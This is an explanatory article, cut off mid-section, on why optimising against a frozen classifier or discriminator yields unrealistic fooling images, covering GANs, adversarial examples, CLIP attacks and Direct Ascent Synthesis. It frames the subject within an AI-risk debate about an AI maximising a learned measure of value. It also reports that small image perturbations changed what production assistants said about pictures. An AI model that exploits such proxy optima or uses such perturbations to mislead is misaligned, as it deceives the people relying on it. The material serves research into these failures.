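# Why optimising against a fixed discriminator gives unrealistic outputs, and what GANs show about it

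## Discriminators, generators and what it means to freeze one

A neural network can learn to tell pictures of faces from other pictures with very few mistakes. It gives each picture a number, high for faces and low for everything else. A computer can then search among all possible pictures for the one with the highest number.

An image optimised to raise a network's predicted response to faces can score higher than a photograph of a face while looking less like one. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used TRIBE v2, a network that predicts how strongly each region of the brain responds to what a person sees and hears. They searched for the still image with the highest predicted response in the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds more to faces than to other objects. After 3,000 small adjustments, their image reached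 +0.343, about four times the +0.080 for a portrait photograph. It had recognisable eyes, a nose and a mouth, but also a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture that no camera would produce. The comparison rests on a single portrait, and TRIBE v2 is not a face detector in the ordinary sense.

This became a point of dispute about AI risk. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) cited lifelike computer-generated faces as a sign that machine learning might capture human values about as well as it captures faces. Critics replied that a powerful AI would look for whatever its learned measure of value scored highest, and that the highest-scoring "face" looks nothing like a face.

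### Classifiers, discriminators and scores

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds in examples with known labels, compares the network's outputs with those labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) studied a network trained this way on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

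For each class, such a network computes a raw score, which can be any number. A final step, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The difference matters when optimising an image, because a class's probability can rise even if its raw score doesn't. Suppose there are two classes, and an image scores 5 for "face" and 3 for "car". The softmax gives "face" a probability of about 0.88. If the "car" score drops to 1, that probability rises to about 0.98, although the "face" score is still 5. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score. When they tried maximising the probability instead, the images were less distinct.

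A discriminator is a classifier with two classes, real and generated. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), it learns to distinguish real images from those produced by a second network, the generator. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, stresses that its training is ordinary. The discriminator receives one batch of examples from the dataset, labelled 1, and one batch from the generator, labelled 0, and learns to predict the label. Its score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the input is real.

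A face detector and the discriminator of a face-making GAN therefore learn different things. The detector is trained on faces alongside cars, dogs and landscapes, while the discriminator is trained on photographs of faces alongside a generator's attempts at faces, and its training data may not include any cars.

Either kind of network can be very accurate. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, tested a network on photographs of faces and on artificial faces from Nvidia's GAN StyleGAN2, and it labelled 97% of them correctly. But accuracy is an average over one collection of test examples. In the same paper, a different network, built to detect manipulated videos, was only 49% accurate on clips from a collection it had not trained on. A search for the highest-scoring image can move much further from the training examples than those clips were.

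### Gradient ascent on an input

The usual method of search is gradient ascent. To a computer, a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, and the method adjusts all of them at once:

1. Start from some image, such as a uniform grey or random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the score.
3. Calculate, for every number in the image, how much the score would change if that number rose slightly. This list of sensitivities is the gradient.
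4. Change each number a little in the direction that raises the score.
5. Repeat from step 2, hundreds or thousands of times.

Training uses the same calculus as gradient ascent on an input, but it changes the weights while the images stay fixed, instead of changing an image while the weights stay fixed.

Simonyan and colleagues illustrate the gradient with a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b. Here I is the image as a list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. If a pixel has a weight of 0.2, brightening it by one unit raises the score by 0.2, regardless of the other pixels' values, so the gradient is w. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular image its score is approximately such a sum, so the computer takes a short step, recomputes the gradient and steps again.

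The linear case also shows why the search needs a limit, since repeatedly adding w to the image raises the score without bound. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared pixel values, which stops those values from growing indefinitely. Bladon and Bent adjusted the image's frequency components instead of its pixels and penalised their total energy. They also subtracted the predicted response of the rest of the cortex, so that the image would not simply excite the whole cortex.

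*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network trained on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. One of its units responded to faces. Used as a face detector, the unit was right 81.7% of the time on a test set where always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. Le and colleagues then searched for the input that activated the unit most, holding the overall magnitude of the image fixed, and reported that the result confirmed the unit had learned the concept of a face. They also noted that such searches can get stuck on a local peak. The image a search finds may therefore not be the highest-scoring one possible.

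### The GAN game

A generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers, z, into an output such as an image, G(z). A different z gives a different image, so the generator defines a probability distribution over images, p_G. The distribution of real images is p_data.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training the generator by setting it against a discriminator D. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks act on a single quantity, the value function:

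V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, taken over real images x drawn from p_data in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. The first term is highest when the discriminator gives real images a score near 1, and the second when it gives generated images a score near 0. A perfect discriminator would bring V up to zero, while one that scores every image 1/2 gives −log 4, or about −1.39. Training changes the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it.

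In practice, training alternates between the two networks. The algorithm draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones and moves the discriminator's weights one small step. It then draws fresh random numbers and moves the generator's weights one small step. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step but used one in their experiments, which takes the least computation. They also changed the generator's objective from minimising log(1 − D(G(z))) to maximising log D(G(z)). Early in training, the discriminator can reject the generator's crude images with near certainty, which makes the first objective almost flat and leaves the generator with hardly any gradient. The second gives a much stronger gradient at that stage.

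The generator never receives a real image. It receives only the discriminator's gradient, which measures how the score would change if each pixel of the generated image changed (step 3 of the list above). The training algorithm then backpropagates this gradient to the generator's weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out what the best possible discriminator would be for any given generator. Take one image x. Its contribution to V is

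p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x))

where p_data(x) is the probability density of x among real images and p_G(x) is its density among the generator's images. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks at y = a/(a + b), so the optimal discriminator, written D*, is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

If an image is three times as probable under the real data as under the generator, D* gives it 0.75. If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, D* is 1/2 everywhere. Researchers still use the formula for D*. For example, *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026), which presents a method for producing images in one pass, uses it to analyse how GAN generators learn.

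The optimal discriminator compares two densities. Dividing D*(x) by 1 − D*(x) gives the density ratio p_data(x)/p_G(x), and Goodfellow treats estimating this ratio as the key idea of GANs. A high score means that x is much more common among real images than among this generator's images, so the correct score for the same x changes when the generator changes. Where both densities are zero, for images that neither the world nor the generator ever produces, the formula has no value. Goodfellow and colleagues mention in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined there, but a real network returns a number for every input.

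### Three ways to optimise against a discriminator

Freezing a network means not updating its weights while an optimiser tries to raise the score the network gives. People often confuse three procedures, only two of which involve freezing in this sense.

| Procedure | What the optimiser changes | The discriminator | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for one input | The pixels of one image | Frozen | One high-scoring image |
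| Train a generator against a frozen discriminator | The generator's weights | Frozen | A generator, which turns any z into an image |
| Train both together | The weights of both networks | Updated in turn with the generator | A generator, and a discriminator fitted to it |

A search for one input can change every pixel freely, and the classifier doesn't have to come from a GAN. A generator is more constrained, because it can only make images that some setting of its weights allows, and the same weights must work for every z. When both networks train together, the discriminator keeps changing. If the generator finds a strange image with a high score, that image appears in the discriminator's next batch with the label 0, and the score for similar images falls.

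Some of the confusion comes from the word "fixed". *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Creswell, White and colleagues, 2017) describes ordinary GAN training as updating one model's parameters while the other's stay fixed. When the models take turns after every step, each stays fixed for only one step at a time. The same survey says that an optimal discriminator "may be frozen" while the generator goes on training, which taken literally is the procedure in the middle row of the table. It later describes the discriminator catching up again after the generator changes. This is essential because a discriminator is optimal only for the generator it was fitted to. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in the original GAN paper against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then map many different values of z to the same image, a failure now called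 mode collapse.

The lifelike faces that people associate with GANs come from training both networks together. After training, the generator makes each new face from a fresh z, without using the discriminator or searching for a high score. The quality of these faces is therefore poor evidence about what either of the other two procedures would produce.

### Two senses of "realistic"

An image can be realistic in a statistical sense or a human one. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) defines an image as statistically realistic if it is a plausible sample from the distribution of real data. This depends on which data is used, so a scan of a handwritten digit is realistic as a digit but not as a holiday photograph.

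The most probable sample may also be implausible. Theis gives the example of a simulated coin with a very slight bias towards heads. The most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw the program print that would suspect a bug. So "probable under the real data" has to mean that an image is typical of the data, which the image with the highest density may not be.

In the human sense, an image is realistic if people accept it as real. Many formal definitions of realism instead compare whole distributions. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) points out that realism is then a property of a set of images, while people judge one image at a time.

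People and networks also give different verdicts. The 2,203 students whom Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested accepted 69% of the StyleGAN2 faces as real, but only 67% of the genuine photographs. The network that scored 97% was tested on faces from the same pool, so the generated faces differed from photographs in ways the network could detect but most people missed. The students also rejected a third of the photographs, even though these were real data. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites several studies in which people judged GAN faces more realistic than real ones, an effect called hyperrealism. The effect does not hold for every generator. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which forms images by removing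 noise in stages. Their 172 participants saw each face for under three seconds, classified 65% correctly, and accepted the real faces more often than the artificial ones.

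## Why the highest-scoring input is not the most realistic one

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for the images that two well-known classifiers would score highest. They had hoped for recognisable pictures but mostly found static or abstract patterns, which they called "fooling images". The networks labelled these images as objects such as "starfish" or "baseball", often with more than 99% confidence.

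A fooling input is one that scores very high for a class although people do not recognise it as a member. It need not resemble any real example. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a real input that changes the network's classification but hardly changes what a person sees. Nguyen and colleagues mention a photograph of a lion that a network relabelled "library" after a change invisible to people. An ordinary classification error is a wrong label for an unaltered input that nobody searched for. AlexNet, the larger of the two classifiers, gave the wrong first label to 42.6% of ordinary test photographs.

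What people recognise in an image depends partly on how they are asked. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose from several labels the one a computer had probably given to an image. For most of the adversarial images, they chose the computer's label at rates well above chance. So an image may still count as a fooling image if it contains hints of its class, as long as nobody would name that class unprompted.

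### A classifier learns where classes divide

A classifier estimates which class an input came from. It does not estimate how common such inputs are. Bayes' rule shows how the second quantity drops out:

p(class | x) = p(x | class) · p(class) / p(x)

If x becomes a million times rarer under every class, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, so the left-hand side doesn't change.

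A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Suppose that inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes. Class A follows a bell curve centred on +1 and class B a bell curve centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of how many times likelier A is than B, are then

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

The squared terms cancel, leaving a straight line. The confidence that x belongs to A is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

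| x | Confidence in class A | Density of class A, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The most typical member of class A, x = 1, gets a confidence of only 0.88, because class B produces such numbers fairly often too. At x = 10 the confidence exceeds 0.99999999, although class A yields a number that large only about once in 10¹⁹ draws. This confidence is correct if the number came from one of the two classes, since A is then about 500 million times likelier than B. But someone who looked for a typical member of A by maximising the score would move away from x = 1 immediately. Since 2x has no maximum, the search would stop only at an imposed limit.

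The same goes for the optimal discriminator D*. If the real data followed the curve for class A and the generator's outputs followed the curve for class B, D*(x) would equal the confidence in the table, even where x is extremely rare in both.

Unlike the ideal classifier in this example, a trained network may also give the wrong score at x = 10. Its training set contains nothing near that point, so the network extrapolates from the region where the data lie, and no labelled example corrects the result.

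### Why these regions are large and easy to reach

Almost no possible image resembles a photograph. The number of possible 256 by 256 pixel images, with 256 levels for each colour, has about 473,000 digits, and a classifier with a thousand classes assigns every one of these images to a class. Nguyen and colleagues argued that the region assigned to a class may therefore be much larger than the part that real examples occupy. The size of the region doesn't by itself explain why images outside that part should score highly.

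In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an answer based on linearity. Suppose the weighted-sum score is applied to an image of n numbers, with weights of average magnitude m, and each number can change by at most ε. Raising the numbers with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε adds εmn to the score. For an image of 196,608 numbers, with m = 0.001 and ε = 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the gain is about 2. If the score is a log-odds, that raises a confidence of 0.5 to 0.88. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by about 0.004.

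A search for a fooling input need not keep ε small. If each number may change by 0.1, the score can rise by nearly 20, about the log-odds at x = 10 in the table. If the brightness scale is the only limit, a linear classifier's highest-scoring image has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, so the image is a map of the weights' signs. Goodfellow and colleagues drew such a map for a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and noted that a person would not readily connect it with either digit.

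Deep networks are more complicated, but high scores far from the data are just as easy to find. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a deep network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network gave 98.35% of the samples a probability above 0.5 for some digit, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those samples. It labelled 45.3% of them as 5s and none as 8s, so noise alone does not produce every class, but a single gradient step from noise can often produce a chosen one. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this succeeded 75.3% of the time on average.

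Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is a general property of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The argument runs as follows:

1. As long as the same units stay active, the network's raw scores are linear functions of the input.
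2. The network has finitely many patterns of active units. If someone multiplies an input by ever larger numbers, the pattern eventually stops changing.
3. From that point on, the raw score of each class follows a straight line.
4. The class with the steepest line pulls ahead of the others without limit, and the softmax converts its growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final linear piece. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded.

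High confidence far from the data is a consequence of common design choices, and not every classifier must have it. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, for example, each unit responds only to inputs near a stored point, and all classes get roughly equal probabilities far from the data. In the noise test, an RBF network gave no sample a probability above 0.5. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that such units generalise poorly and that deep versions were hard to train. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class can keep confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high.

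The linear account is weaker near real images. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) constructs two classes of images that a linear classifier separates perfectly and for which no adversarial perturbations exist. Perturbing an image in the usual way turns it into a genuine member of the other class. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in trained networks, a real image and its perturbed version lay on different linear pieces of the function, and that the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Neither result undermines the theorem about distant inputs, but both suggest that adversarial perturbations have causes besides linearity.

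### The search experiments of 2014

Nguyen and colleagues used a copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also used LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, where it misclassified only 0.94% of test digits. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which requires the network's scores but not its gradient. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. In each round it picks one of these images, alters it at random, and runs the network on the result. If the altered image scores higher than the current best image for any class, it replaces that image.

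The experiment used two image encodings. In the pixel encoding, every pixel had its own colour values, and evolution altered them independently. In the pattern encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. Evolution altered this network instead of the pixels. People had already used the pattern encoding on the website Picbreeder, where visitors choose which images survive, to breed pictures that both they and AlexNet could identify. So if evolution with this encoding produced unrecognisable images, the encoding alone could not explain it.

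| Network | Encoding | Rounds of evolution | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The figure of 88.11% was similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural images. Even the pixel encoding gave at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, following the method of Simonyan and colleagues but maximising the softmax probability rather than the raw score. They reached 99.99% confidence with images that were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty made the images more recognisable and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

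The median for pixel-encoded images was low in 2014 because the search stopped too early, not because AlexNet resisted plain static. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran the experiment in *SPOOF*. With the original settings, about 8,000 evaluations per class, the median was 25.89%, close to the old result. With 50,000 evaluations per class, it rose to 99.91%. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a network has no fooling inputs.

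Many of the pattern-encoded images contained features of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "remote control" had a grid of buttons, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Often a motif repeated across the whole image, and in many cases removing some of the copies lowered the network's confidence slightly. A photograph rarely shows a dozen sets of stitching, but each extra set added to the network's confidence. This resembles the one-dimensional example, where x does distinguish the classes but the search pushes it to a value that no member of the class has.

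Nguyen and colleagues next checked whether other networks would label the images the same way. They trained two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the images evolved on one copy got the same label from the other, compared with about 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. But only 6.1% scored at least 99% on both. Agreement was lower between networks with different designs. AlexNet and the more accurate GoogLeNet agreed on the label for 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet.

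One might then hope that several networks together would be hard to fool. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the average confidence of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 rounds the median was 65.2%, and images for 231 of the 1,000 classes scored at least 90%. Averaging did not remove the fooling inputs, because evolution could search for images that raised all three scores at once. (Their attempts to retrain networks on fooling images had mixed results.)

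Their leading explanation was the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input, so it only has to place boundaries between classes. A generative model learns the joint probability p(y, x), which also gives p(x), the probability of the input. Such a model could discount a confident label wherever p(x) is tiny, as it is at x = 10 in the table. In 2014 no generative model could handle images as varied as ImageNet's, so they left the idea untested.

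The one-dimensional example supports this diagnosis well, since it shows that even an ideal discriminative model has fooling inputs. A learned p(x) is a less certain remedy, because it is itself the output of a network and can be wrong far from the data. Hein and colleagues cite reports of generative models that gave high densities to inputs outside the class they were meant to model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model whose error rate in classifying handwritten digits rose from 0.88% to 97.5% after adversarial perturbation.

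### Predictive patterns that people do not see

A rival account holds that the optimiser exploits features that really do predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most damaging permitted change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. An example could be a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. Standard training does not distinguish such a texture from a pair of ears, since both improve accuracy.

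Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations carry such features:

1. They took CIFAR-10 photographs and chose a wrong target class for each original class, for example "cat" for every dog.
2. They perturbed each photograph slightly until a standard network assigned it to the target class.
3. They relabelled the photograph with the target class, so that to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled.
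4. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. Everything a person could see in its training images pointed to the wrong class, so it must have learned from the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random instead, accuracy rose to 63.3%, although a small part of that may come from visible features that leaked into the perturbations.

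The two accounts predict different things about fooling inputs. If the cause is extrapolation into empty regions, the images need not contain anything predictive of real photographs. A network trained on them alone should learn nothing useful, and they should fool a second network only to the extent that it extrapolates in the same way. If the cause is non-robust features, the images should contain patterns that also occur in real photographs, and they should fool any network that has learned those patterns. A good estimate of p(x) would help against extrapolation, but fixing non-robust features requires training that discourages the network from relying on them.

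Ilyas and colleagues tested perturbed photographs, so their experiment doesn't settle what explains fooling images. Red stitching and grids of buttons are predictive patterns, and 64.4% agreement between separately trained networks is hard to explain if each network's errors are arbitrary. But high confidence seldom carried over from one network to the other, which suggests that much of each image fitted one particular network. The two accounts are also compatible, since a search can take a pattern that is predictive in real photographs and make it stronger than it is in any photograph. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite perturbations by Preetum Nakkiran that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing that generalises.

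Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that researchers still do not agree on the mechanism, and propose a third. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features share directions, which is called superposition. Each feature then slightly activates others. This interference is harmless for ordinary inputs, but an adversary can slightly activate many unrelated features at once so that the interference adds up on one target. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and that training against perturbations reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a real image classifier, and like Ilyas and colleagues, they studied perturbations rather than fooling inputs.

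### Fooling inputs in current vision models

Modern networks still have fooling inputs. Gupta, Adami and Dolson tested a simple search on ImageNet classifiers. It starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keeps each change that raises the confidence. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 98.02% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 99.61% on ViT-B/16, a transformer. In both cases, the search had altered less than 4% of the image. ViT-B/16, the newer design, was easier to fool and passed 95% after about 13,700 tries.

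Many current systems, such as OpenAI's CLIP, do not use a fixed list of classes. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings and scores a pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) optimised a single image to match the titles of ten famous paintings. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles, while the optimised image, which looks like none of them, scored about 0.54 on all ten. Another image, optimised for 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the real test photographs from those classes.

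Freiberger and colleagues attribute the high scores of optimised images to a gap between CLIP's embeddings of images and of text. The gap keeps the embeddings of real photographs from getting very close to those of their captions, so other kinds of images can score higher. When they shifted the two sets of embeddings towards each other, a newly optimised image still outscored 63.2% of the photographs, so the gap explains at most part of the effect.

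In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the one-value-at-a-time search to such embeddings. Their tests included DINOv3, a network trained without text, with the average embedding of 50 photographs of a class as the target. They also tested BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, on chest X-rays and their written reports.

| Network and target | Mean similarity, real images | Mean similarity, nearly blank images | Share of image changed |
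|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class captions | 0.267 | 0.331 | 0.29% |
| CLIP, captions of individual photographs | 0.340 | 0.351 | 0.28% |
| DINOv3, class averages | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.61% |
| BiomedCLIP, X-ray reports | 0.406 | 0.505 | 0.98% |

On DINOv3, the nearly blank images scored higher by median (0.637 against 0.610) but lower on average, because the search failed badly for some classes. Images with the same number of random edits ranked near chance, so the result depends on the search, not on sparse dots themselves. When the researchers gradually blended each nearly blank image into a real photograph of its class, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering near the photograph. The two kinds of image thus sit on separate peaks, and a search that climbs one has no slope leading to the other.

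Cropping, blurring, resizing or compressing these images weakens their effect, and they transfer poorly even between two versions of CLIP that divide the image into patches of different sizes. That fits the extrapolation account better than the shared-features account. Larger versions of DINOv3 were also harder to attack. The search made its target the top match for 96.5% of classes on the small version and 72.5% on the large one. But the search had the same 50,000 tries on each version, and AlexNet's apparent resistance to static disappeared when the search was given more tries.

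There is less evidence on fooling inputs for assistants that answer questions about images in words. Adversarial perturbations do still work on them. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that small changes to a picture could alter what GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other production models reported about it. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues gave one of their nearly blank "X-rays" to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, which answered that it was a black image with no diagnostic content. But they had optimised that image against BiomedCLIP, and such images transfer poorly to other models, so the correct answer is weak evidence of what a search against Qwen3-VL-8B itself would find.

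## When a frozen network does yield realistic images

Optimising against a frozen network can still produce a recognisable picture if the search can reach only some images, stops early, or tries to increase the score of a network trained in another way. The result then depends heavily on the prior, meaning any built-in preference for some images over others that does not come from the score.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

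Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, made pictures from captions with frozen CLIP models and nothing else. These are the same kind of image-and-caption scorers that nearly blank images can fool. Their method, DAS for short, differs from plain gradient ascent in how it stores the image and in what it does to the image before scoring it:

1. Store the image as a stack of layers, from a single pixel (1x1) up to full size (224x224).
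2. Enlarge every layer to full size and add them all together.
3. Shift the sum by a random distance, up to 56 pixels in each direction, and add random noise.
4. Score the result against the caption with three frozen CLIP models.
5. Adjust the values in all the layers at once to raise the score, and repeat from step 2. Fort and Whitaker used 100 steps.

The layers change how quickly the search moves towards different kinds of image, but they don't rule any out, since the 224x224 layer could hold any picture by itself. A value in the 1x1 layer affects the whole picture, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at all 50,176 pixel positions. Those gradients add up if the score would rise when a whole region darkens, but cancel if it would rise when neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, as in static. Broad shapes and colours therefore develop faster than fine patterns, which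 matters a great deal in a search of only 100 steps.

With random shifts, the search raises the average score over many positions. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, averaging over shifts is the same as blurring the weights, so a pattern that relies on exact pixel positions gains little. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024) used similar random changes in an earlier method, and gives the intuition that if an image shows a bird, a slightly altered copy should show a bird too.

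Fort and Whitaker also found that optimising the pixels directly, without these aids, gave noise. A recognisable picture emerged as they added the aids, although CLIP supplied the score throughout. This is good evidence that freezing alone does not explain fooling images. They also report that the pictures have the frequency spectrum of natural photographs, in which power falls with the square of the frequency. The spectrum is weaker evidence about CLIP, because a sum of layers of many sizes has more coarse variation than fine even if its values are random.

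Their evidence is sample images, without quality scores. A few good samples are enough to refute the claim that a frozen network always yields nonsense, but they can't show how often the method works or how close its images come to real photographs. *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. It used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which runs real and generated images through a recognition network and compares the averages and spreads of the network's internal features. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

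Their method stores the image as a small network, much like the pattern encoding in the 2014 experiments, and fills in coarse structure before detail. The full version also starts from a blurred photograph with a similar caption and pulls the result towards the CLIP embeddings of real photographs. A plain version starts from random weights and uses no photographs.

| Method | Similarity to caption (× 100) | FID |
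|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues (pixels, random changes) | 61.4 | 140.1 |
| DAS, one CLIP model | 22.7 | 161.8 |
| DAS, three CLIP models | 36.9 | 121.6 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, plain version | 46.9 | 92.7 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, full version | 38.6 | 72.5 |
| Latent diffusion (a trained image generator) | not given | 23.3 |

By this measure, DAS images are far from realistic, and with a single CLIP model they score worse than those from the older pixel method. FID is imperfect here because it penalises a painterly picture for not resembling a photograph, even when its subject is obvious. D'Orazio and colleagues were also testing a competing method. Still, the table shows that caption similarity is a poor guide to realism. The images of Kazemi and colleagues match their captions best by a wide margin, with nearly twice the similarity that real photographs reached in the experiments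 with nearly blank images. Yet their FID is almost double that of the full method. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the target.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) later used DAS in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* to test whether a model that handles both text and images represents the word "Jupiter" and a picture of Jupiter in similar ways. They used DAS to make an image that produces a pattern of activity in one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B similar to the pattern a word produces there. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, what the image depicted. GPT-5 should recognise little in an image that merely fools Gemma, so this is a fair test of whether the image has real content.

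For the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations when the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?". Guessing among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. Wybitul and colleagues chose DAS because unconstrained pixel searches tend to find patterns peculiar to one model. They also added a prior of their own, a weighting towards the middle of the picture that encourages one central object. They say that people cannot reliably recognise the images, and that a failed attempt does not prove the layer lacks the concept, because the optimiser may have failed.

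### Searching a generator's inputs

A trained generator can restrict the search much more tightly. If the optimiser can change only the generator's input z, it can reach only images the generator can make. For a generator that turns 100 numbers into a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, those images form a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space.

Brodie, Rasmussen and colleagues, in *CoachGAN*, an early example, searched this surface with a frozen discriminator. They took a finished GAN, froze both networks, and repeatedly updated z alone:

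z ← z − η · ∂L/∂z, where L = −D(G(z))

η is the step size, and lowering L raises the discriminator's score for the generated image. With a GAN trained on celebrity faces, the procedure turned a faint outline of glasses into clear glasses. With a larger GAN, it removed a blob of colour from a man's head and closed a gap in a woman's neck.

Brodie and colleagues then let the optimiser change the pixels of the generated image directly, with the same discriminator still frozen. The images became blurred and full of artifacts, but the discriminator still classified them as real. Both searches maximised the same frozen score, so their results differed because they could reach different sets of images. The search over z probably also benefited from the discriminator's training on this generator's outputs, which included labelled examples of the kind of image that search visits.

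The measured gains were small. FID improved from 17.95 to 16.43 on the celebrity faces and from 16.74 to 16.55 on StyleGAN, but worsened slightly, from 24.22 to 24.34, on pictures of bedrooms. Brodie and colleagues also kept the searches short, at ten steps for the small GANs and one for the large ones, because longer searches could turn a face into someone else's. When a face already looked real, the search moved it towards features the discriminator scored highly without making it more realistic. Heads turned to face the camera, pictures grew brighter, and fringes and bald patches shrank. The generator kept the images face-like, but they were no longer representative of the faces in the data.

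### Why adversarial training changes the result

It is also possible to leave every pixel free and change the network that supplies the score. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from images that an optimiser has altered to mislead it. The training minimises

E[ max L(x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ of length at most ε

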